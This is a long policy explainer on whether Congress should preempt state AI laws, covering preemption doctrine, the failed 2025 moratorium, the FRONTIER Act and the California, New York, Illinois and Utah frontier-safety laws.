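# Federal preemption of state AI laws: the dispute before the 120th Congress

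## What preemption means and how the dispute reached the 120th Congress

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Companies normally have to obey both, but Congress can decide that only federal rules apply to a given subject. Since 2025 its members have argued over whether to do this for artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, while many states have passed AI laws of their own. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a bloc of left-wing Democrats, counted around 100 AI measures adopted or enacted by 38 states in 2025 alone. California, New York and Illinois now regulate the companies that build the most powerful models.

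The next Congress, the 120th, convenes on January 3, 2027, for a two-year term. It can override state AI laws with federal safeguards, set a federal minimum that states may exceed, or leave the state laws alone. Democrats will control both the House of Representatives and the Senate, while President Donald Trump, a Republican, can veto legislation.

### How federal law displaces state law

Congress's power to preempt state law comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it regardless of their own state's laws. Congress uses this power routinely. In *Federal Preemption*, Congressional Research Service attorneys Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) list drugs and medical devices, banking, air transport, securities, car safety and tobacco among the industries that preemptive federal statutes shape. They also sort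 the case law into a few categories.

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute a clause specifying which state laws the statute displaces. Congress often adds a savings clause, which lists the state laws that remain in force.

Conflict preemption does not require an express preemption clause. A court finds it when a company cannot comply with both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Field preemption applies when a court concludes that federal regulation of a subject, such as nuclear safety, leaves no room for state law.

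Judges apply these categories more broadly than a lay reader might expect. The Supreme Court has found it "impossible" to obey two laws even where a company could have avoided the conflict by taking its product off the market. A statute can also displace state laws that its preemption clause doesn't cover. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court held that federal car-safety regulation blocked certain claims under state law, although the statute's preemption clause did not reach them. A legislator who wants to protect a state law therefore can't assume that leaving it out of the clause is enough.

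A rule of interpretation called the presumption against preemption, by contrast, favors the states. Under it, judges assume that Congress did not mean to override the states' general power to protect health, safety and welfare unless that purpose is clear. But the Supreme Court has applied the presumption in some cases and ignored it in others. Since a 2016 decision, according to Adkins and colleagues, several federal appeals courts have dropped it for express preemption clauses, while one has kept it for areas that states historically regulate. Drafters of an AI bill therefore can't count on judges to read a vague clause for or against the states, which is a large part of why the two sides fight so hard over wording.

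### A minimum, a uniform standard and a moratorium

Even among people who want a federal AI law, much of the dispute is about what form preemption should take. A federal floor sets a minimum standard that states may exceed but not undercut, while a ceiling sets a uniform standard that they may not exceed. A moratorium bans state AI laws for a set period, with or without federal rules to replace them.

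An example shows how much these differ. Suppose a state requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Congress then passes a law requiring them to publish a safety plan, but not to have an audit.

If Congress sets a federal minimum, states can require more. For example, a developer that must publish a plan under federal law must also pay for an audit in a state that requires one.

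If Congress has set a uniform standard that covers audits, the plan is all that the law requires of any developer. The state cannot enforce its audit requirement unless Congress changes the law, even if the state's legislators believe that the audits were finding problems.

Under a moratorium, the state keeps its audit law on the books but cannot enforce it until the moratorium ends. If Congress passes the moratorium without a safety-plan requirement, the developer does not have to provide either a plan or an audit during those years.

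If Congress passes the safety-plan law without mentioning the states, the developer has to go to court and argue conflict preemption, which is not easy to prove. A company can obey both laws by publishing a plan and hiring an auditor. Its lawyers would therefore have to persuade a judge that Congress left audits out on purpose, to limit what anyone could demand, and that the state is frustrating that purpose. The state would reply that Congress had simply not dealt with audits yet. The Supreme Court treats the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone" and looks for it mainly in the text of the statute, so both sides could cite the text's silence in support of their arguments.

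The arguments on both sides predate the dispute over AI. According to Adkins and colleagues, supporters of broad preemption usually cite the benefits of uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents cite the value of letting states experiment, the closer accountability of state and local government, and the role of state courts in compensating people whom regulators failed to protect. The new element in 2025 was the proposal to displace state law on a subject where Congress had created almost nothing to replace it.

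### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

House Republicans made the first attempt in the spring of 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and immigration bill that carried most of Trump's domestic agenda. The text, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, began: "No State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation". It covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, which include software that helps to decide who gets a job or a benefit. States could not have enforced existing laws or new ones. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, an explainer from a think tank that favors preemption, described a somewhat narrower ban, which applied to laws that specifically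 target AI. The sponsors offered no federal AI rules in exchange.

McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* reports that the House passed the bill on May 22, 2025. The vote was 215 to 214, which is weak evidence of members' views on the moratorium because they were voting on the whole package.

In the Senate, the moratorium ran into a procedural problem. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A flat ban on state AI laws looks very much like such a provision. Ted Cruz of Texas, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the rule by turning the ban into a funding condition, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. States would have to observe a "temporary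 pause" on AI regulation to remain eligible for additional money from the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. This was no longer strictly preemption, since a state could have kept its AI laws and given up the money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the change.

Tying the moratorium to broadband funding solved the problem with the rules but made the moratorium harder to defend politically. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee, could now tell colleagues that Cruz was holding $42 billion in broadband funding hostage. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists an unusual set of opponents: 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organizations from the conservative Heritage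 Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some disliked the risk to popular internet grants.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had argued that Cruz's text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. But Blackburn abandoned the deal during a 27-hour series of votes on amendments and joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Susan Collins of Maine in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

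Opponents of preemption have cited the 99 votes ever since, but not all of those votes came from opponents of preemption. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment, so Cruz himself voted to remove his own provision, and some senators presumably voted with the majority because the provision was already doomed. The governors and attorneys general who had opposed it in the preceding weeks are better evidence of how little support there was for a ban on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House committee responsible for most technology law, promised to keep trying: "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end."

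### The defense bill

The second attempt came four months later. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recalls. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and members often try to attach proposals that can't pass alone. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were leading the effort to add a preemption provision to the defense bill. Technology lobbyists were also pushing for the provision to head off state regulation, particularly in New York and California.

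This time supporters sought to preempt only some state AI laws, but opponents considered it the same bargain as in the summer. The Congressional Progressive Caucus voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption or moratorium language, warning of an "unnecessary regulatory vacuum". A bipartisan majority of state attorneys general also wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it.

On December 2 Scalise conceded to reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, but said Republicans were "still looking at other places", according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). His explanation concerned only the choice of bill, but Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported fierce resistance from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors, much the same alliance that had defeated the moratorium.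 The House passed the defense bill without preemption on December 10, and it became law that month. Congress was evidently willing to legislate on AI in other ways, since the law includes a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies, which Kraus (2026) describes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

### From the executive order to the FRONTIER Act

Trump signed an executive order the day after the House vote. The Spokesman-Review noted that Congress had by then twice declined to act. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed federal agencies to work against state AI laws through lawsuits, funding conditions and agency proceedings. Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, and he told two of his advisers to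 draft a recommendation. The order put pressure on states but gave AI developers no federal rule to follow. Several agencies had deadlines that fell by March 11, 2026, but according to the Washington Legal Foundation, only the Department of Justice met its own, by setting up a litigation task force on January 9.

In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework* urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." It also recommended federal measures, including protections for children, to be carried out without a new federal rulemaking body. The framework presented these recommendations to legislators as bullet points and did not include a bill.

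On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they formally introduce a bill, as Obernolte's office explains in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would face federal transparency rules and independent audits. The moratorium and the federal rules would both sunset, or expire, after three years unless Congress renewed them.

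The draft's ban was narrower than the one proposed in the summer of 2025. It would last three years instead of ten and cover only state regulation of how models are built, instead of nearly all AI regulation. For the first time, the ban was paired with a detailed federal regime. The draft also had a Democratic co-author, but Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation of its own, with a leading House Democrat undercutting the draft within a week. Some supporters of federal safety rules were also unconvinced. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's view that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

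The sponsors then introduced the part about the most advanced models separately, on July 23, 2026, as the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, they promised a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of mass casualties or about $1 billion in damage from a single AI incident. One of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the bill "not perfect" but backed it as something that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law."

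The FRONTIER Act had not passed by the elections. House leaders sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and in September LegiScan's legislative tracking entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published late that month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

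### The elections and the end of the 119th Congress

In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that lawmakers, aides and advocates were soon describing plans for many AI bills, after two years in which the Republican majority had concentrated on promoting the technology. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any such bill still has to get past Trump.

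The change of control matters more because bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next. A bill expires unless Congress passes it in the two-year term in which it was introduced (Library of Congress, 2020). This is true even of a bill that has cleared its committee (Senator Bingaman's office, *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed*, 2010). The FRONTIER Act will therefore lapse in January unless it becomes law in the last weeks of the 119th Congress. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, with a new number, before committees that Democrats will lead.

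They need not introduce the same bill, and Trahan has signaled that she would not. In July she praised the FRONTIER Act for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on." On November 19, after the elections, she outlined revisions that would preserve stronger state laws, making the bill much closer to a federal minimum.

Her revisions feature in *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), a preview of the new Congress's AI agenda from Broadband Breakfast, a news outlet that also runs policy conferences. On November 25, journalists Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum and Lauren Feiner of The Verge set out the choices behind their upcoming panels. On preemption, the choice was whether Congress would establish baseline protections or bar states from imposing stricter safety requirements. Kern thought Democrats might push for stronger safeguards in 2027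 instead of accepting concessions negotiated under the old majority. That is a reasonable guess about their incentives, although Trump could veto the bill and leave those safeguards without effect.

The panel on preemption met on December 1 at the National Press Club in Washington, during a conference called "Broadband and AI in the Next Congress". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the three speakers who joined Kern on stage agreed that AI needs more oversight. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, opposed broad preemption. He wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to keep authority over subjects such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted one consistent standard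 for all 50 states. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that any state has enacted, and to leave the remaining clashes between state and federal law to ordinary conflict preemption.

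## What the states have enacted and why they want to keep the power

State legislatures have passed AI laws on subjects ranging from biological weapons to layoff notices. The preemption dispute centers on three of them: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) and Illinois's SB 315. All three apply to developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train.

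### The three frontier-safety laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one that eventually became law. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, and in September 2025 he signed the milder SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same pattern across the states, where the strictest proposals failed and bills that mirror what the industry already does became law.

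New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Legislators then rewrote it to align with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Illinois enacted a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as built on the same template. Similar bills are at an earlier stage in Michigan and Massachusetts.

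The three laws share their main definitions, which first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer," a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A model that reached the same abilities with less computing would fall outside all three laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

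These laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

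A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it does next. The framework must also cover how the company protects model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and how it handles risks from models that its own staff use. The states let the company set the thresholds, but the attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its framework. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

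| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
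| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Publish, follow and review yearly | Publish, follow and review yearly |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
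| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

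Only California's law is in force so far. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The other two take effect two days before the new Congress convenes, so there is very little experience yet of how these laws work in practice.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, differs most from the California and New York laws in requiring an audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it the first US law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills included outside evaluation, but legislators in both states removed it. In Illinois, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Neither side may have a financial interest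 in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer picks and pays the auditor, and the auditor checks compliance with the law's safety-framework rules, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe.

New York's RAISE Act includes neither audits nor whistleblower protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists both among the provisions that legislators dropped. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) lets a new office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the office's costs. Illinois has a similar filing requirement.

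All three laws are mild given the harms they describe. None lets state officials stop a release on safety grounds. The theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a frontier model without triggering a report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior after an incident report. It also finds that a company that retaliates against a whistleblower faces a penalty of only $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other violations of the act.

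### State laws on other uses of AI

Most state AI laws don't address catastrophic risks. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. Its SB 942 requires large providers to embed a hidden watermark in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting it. California has since enacted more AI laws, with more than a dozen in 2025 alone, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

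Legislators of both parties have taken an interest in chatbots, mainly out of concern for children. New York has adopted rules for chatbots and for labeling synthetic media. In Utah, where Republicans control the legislature, the House passed a Companion Chatbot Safety Act and a measure against non-consensual deepfakes (fake images or video of real people) in early 2026, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026). States have also taken up mental health treatment, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

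Other laws concern decisions about people's jobs and money. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) noted that it was the only state law Trump's executive order criticized by name. Colorado's legislators had already postponed it in 2025. Connecticut's SB 5 requires employers that file mass-layoff notices to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

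A rule about lending or deepfakes mostly governs how a company uses AI on people in the state, while a frontier law like SB 53 governs how a company builds and manages a model that it will sell everywhere. The difference matters for preemption, but some laws do both, and a preemption clause that separates building from using would need a way to classify them.

### The case for state authority

State officials most often argue that Congress has not acted. When Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but were unwilling because many were captive to special interests, according to Capitol News Illinois. Thad Claggett, a Republican legislator in Ohio who is working on his own AI bill, told Axios that he knew how hard it was for Congress to deal with "leading-edge stuff," but that Ohio would keep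 working to protect its people.

This is hard to dispute as a description of the last two years, but it is a better argument for passing state laws than for keeping them. If Congress adopted serious federal rules, the complaint would no longer apply, and Pritzker's wording suggests that he would welcome a federal version of the Illinois law. To justify keeping their power, the states need reasons that would still hold under a federal law, and they offer two.

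One argument for leaving the power with the states is that they can experiment. At the December panel, Utah representative Doug Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy," a phrase that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. Keith reports that Fiefia argued states can try different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to build on. There is decent evidence that this has happened. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the frontier provisions of the Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, closely tracked the three state laws. The draft also proposed to license outside auditors, an idea Virginia's legislators had considered in an earlier version of a bill before settling for a study. CSIS concludes that Congress should learn from the states' work instead of treating it as an impediment.

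The experiment has limits that its defenders tend not to mention. A good test compares places that adopt a rule with places that don't. But a handful of developers sell the same models in every state, so an audit in Illinois changes conditions in Indiana too, and nobody will be able to compare catastrophes per state. The Illinois law can still show what an audit costs, whether competent auditors exist, and whether their reports reveal anything the developer had not disclosed. That would be worth knowing before Congress wrote a national audit rule, but it will take time because the audits don't begin until 2028 and the state's first report on safety incidents is due in January 2029.

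The states' other lasting argument is speed. Fiefia objected to a three-year federal ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI." A state legislature can amend a law faster than Congress can. For example, Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, and the bill to replace its text was before the state Senate on January 8. State Senator Edly-Allen, the Illinois sponsor, said in a statement from Illinois Senate Democrats that the purpose was to have safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs."

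But even a law passed quickly can take effect much later. New York's law will take effect more than a year after Hochul signed it, Illinois has put off its central requirements until 2028, and Colorado delayed its entire law. The states' advantage is probably greatest in responding to a harm that voters can already see, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself. The advantage is less obvious for risks that nobody has yet observed, where the main difficulty is knowing what to require.

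### Utah's "unfixable" bill

Fiefia's own bill shows that the dispute crosses party lines. Before entering politics, he managed a team at Google that helped companies use one of its early AI models. He came to believe that the big technology companies "were worried about making money," he told Broadband Breakfast (*Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI*). In January 2026 he introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, in the Utah House.

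The bill used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and imposed similar duties. It required developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The substitute text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), went further than California's law in a few places. It counted the theft of model weights as a reportable incident even if no one was hurt. It also protected any employee of a frontier developer who reported a danger, while California's main protections cover only staff who work on the risk of safety incidents.

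It also added child safety rules for large frontier developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. These developers would have had to publish a child protection plan and report any case in which the chatbot behaved toward a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would amount to intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress.

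A Utah House committee endorsed HB 286 on January 27 by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The White House then wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The one-sentence memo, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), says the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill and calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda."

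The memo gave no legal or practical reason, and Fiefia told NPR that he never got one (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). Describing the administration's broader view, White House officials told Bloomberg Government that they support protections for children and against deepfakes, but that the rules should ultimately come from Washington (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*). That would explain why they opposed a Utah bill meant to protect children, but not the word "unfixable," which suggests that no amendment would have satisfied them.

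HB 286 never reached a vote of the full House. The bill history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House "circled" the bill, postponing debate, on February 5, a week before the date on the memo. Most accounts nevertheless credit the White House with killing it, and PYMNTS wrote that the letter "had its intended effect." The administration may well have been lobbying before it put anything in writing, but some Utah legislators may have had doubts of their own. House Speaker Mike Schultz said lawmakers would keep studying the subject and that he understood the administration's concerns, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported. Fiefia withdrew the bill, and on March 6 the House filed it with the bills that had not passed, as BillTrack50 (2026) records.

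Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia, after opposing the White House, ran for the state Senate and defeated a sitting Republican, Dan McCay, in the primary. McCay had been glad to see the bill die and described himself as "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations." Many things affect a primary, so calling this a vote for AI regulation would be a stretch, but it suggests that a Republican in a conservative state can defy Trump on the subject and win.

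Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. He says Utah legislators are now considering mandatory audits as well, and are trying to work out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, which is the weakness in Illinois's version. They also want to avoid expanding the state government, which rules out having public officials do the audits.

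### Joint statements by state officials

Many other state officials, including many Republicans, have shared Fiefia's position. The 40 attorneys general who opposed the 2025 moratorium came from both parties, and the 17 governors who opposed it were all Republicans.

State legislators also sent letters. In 2025 dozens of Utah lawmakers, including Fiefia and leading House Republicans, signed one against the ten-year moratorium, KSL NewsRadio reported. Utah had passed some of the country's first AI regulations and set up a "sandbox," a program in which companies develop safeguards with the government. KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws* reports that the lawmakers feared losing both. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said several members of the US House had told his staff they hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill when they voted for it.

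In the spring of 2026, after the White House intervened in Utah, 50 Republican state lawmakers signed a joint letter. They were "deeply concerned" about officials who pressed legislators "in Utah and other states" to abandon AI safety bills, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026). The signers were a small share of the country's several thousand Republican state legislators, but it is unusual for any group of them to rebuke a Republican White House in public.

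These statements are poor evidence of how the officials would respond if Congress offered real federal rules in exchange for preemption, because many of them want such rules. Cox is the clearest example. In a 2025 interview for KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*, he conceded that "a hodgepodge" of state laws would make the country fall behind, but defended Utah's law, saying it didn't tell companies how to develop their models. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) quotes him as saying in February 2026, after the memo on HB 286, that "regulation should be left to the states."

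By September, Utah Governor Cox was asking Congress for a national framework with mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection. Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, reports that Cox and other Republican governors had joined Democratic governors in urging federal guardrails, while Trump was calling concerns about AI a "HOAX." Cox's request is consistent with his support for "states' rights" on AI if he wants federal rules on how developers build models and state rules on how AI affects residents. It also shows that a governor can support states' rights without wanting states to regulate every aspect of AI.

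### Whether one state can legislate for the whole country

Critics of state regulation object on democratic as well as economic grounds. A frontier developer trains one model and sells it nationwide, so a law in any large state affects how the company operates everywhere. If Illinois requires an audit, a developer in San Francisco has to hire an auditor to do business in Chicago. Its customers in Texas are then affected by a law they had no vote on. Newsom openly sought influence beyond California. His signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

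The formal answer is that each state regulates only what happens within its borders. New York's legislators rewrote their act to cover only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The change may help in court, but it does little to meet the objection, because any model that New Yorkers can use over the internet operates partly in New York.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish its safety plans and tell the truth about them. Texans can read those plans too, and the law doesn't stop them from using any model. The objection that California is governing other states would be much stronger if a state dictated how a company trained its models or forbade it to release one. SB 1047 went some way in that direction, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

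The state laws also allow for federal standards. California and New York can let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least about as strict, although New York still wants copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with federal law in place of its whole act, but only if the federal law also requires comparable audits. State officials would decide whether the federal standard is good enough. Supporters of preemption object to giving them that power, while the states see it as their only protection against a federal law that replaces their rules with weaker ones.

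The states accept the logic of the objection when they restrict their own local governments. California's act overrides any local ordinance adopted since the start of 2025 that deals with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago can't add its own audit rule. Congress might oppose an Illinois audit rule for much the same reason.

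Fiefia proposes leaving catastrophic risks to Washington and harms such as deepfakes to the states. That would concede to the federal government the subject matter of about half of his own bill, HB 286, and almost all of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. He can still defend those laws as substitutes until Congress acts, which is presumably why he is reintroducing HB 286 in full. He won't accept giving up state authority for three years on the basis of federal rules that might be out of date before the ban ended.

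## The case for a single national standard

Supporters of preemption argue, and Fiefia concedes, that some AI risks cross state lines and are the federal government's responsibility. Supporters conclude from this that Congress should stop states from regulating how companies build AI, and many would also limit state rules on how people use it. They tend to treat their points about the national market, small companies, national security and the Constitution as a single argument, but each supports overriding a different set of state laws.

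### Why supporters want one standard

Because a developer sells the same model nationwide, a rule like Illinois's audit requirement affects its business everywhere. The developer can switch off a feature for users in one state fairly cheaply, but it can't train a separate model for each state. As more states add requirements, the strictest state on each point sets the policy for every state, including those whose legislators considered and rejected the same rule.

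Conservatives usually cite California as the strictest state. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, a response to the Senate's 2025 vote against the moratorium, warned Republicans that they had empowered "Sacramento at the expense of Nashville." It compared AI to car emissions, where Republicans had voted to overturn the federal waiver that let California set stricter standards. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) argued that the Constitution's drafters expected Congress to settle matters of national significance, so each day of inaction is "tantamount to delegating AI governance to Sacramento."

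The comparison with cars is imperfect because federal law already regulated car emissions when Congress overrode California, whereas the moratorium would have left AI developers with no equivalent federal rules.

The more basic claim, that one state can set national policy, has become more accurate. In September 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, doubted that any state was about to do so. Only Colorado had passed a sweeping law with extensive duties for developers, and its leaders were considering revisions. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their frontier laws, and the Illinois audit will apply to the largest developers regardless of other states' views. Still, these three laws share a template, so they fall far short of fifty conflicting ones. A strict national law would also solve the problem as well as a lenient one, so the argument doesn't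 show how demanding the federal standard should be.

Another argument for a single standard is that small companies are less able to afford compliance with many different state laws. A startup with ten employees has to follow the same 50 legislatures as a large company, with much less money for lawyers. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that inconsistent rules could be especially expensive for smaller businesses. According to Keith, Schruers thought some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. He also worried that states would define AI products differently, leaving companies unsure which laws covered them.

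The argument that state laws hurt startups is reasonable when applied to a patchwork of laws on hiring software or chatbots, which small companies build and use. It is a poor argument against the three frontier laws, which put most of their duties on the largest developers. The national-market argument is strong against state rules on building models and weaker against rules on using them, since a company can often adapt a product to local law. Someone who accepts both arguments has reasons to preempt a wide range of state laws, but harm to startups is not the best reason to displace SB 53.

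Supporters differ most in their arguments about national security. Some focus on competition with China, and others on control of AI. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* connects Trump's call for "one commonsense federal standard" to an "AI Cold War" that the United States could lose by regulating too heavily. Arnold and Amdur's *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (December 2, 2026) calls for Congress, not the states, to act decisively to control a technology central to national security and foreign relations.

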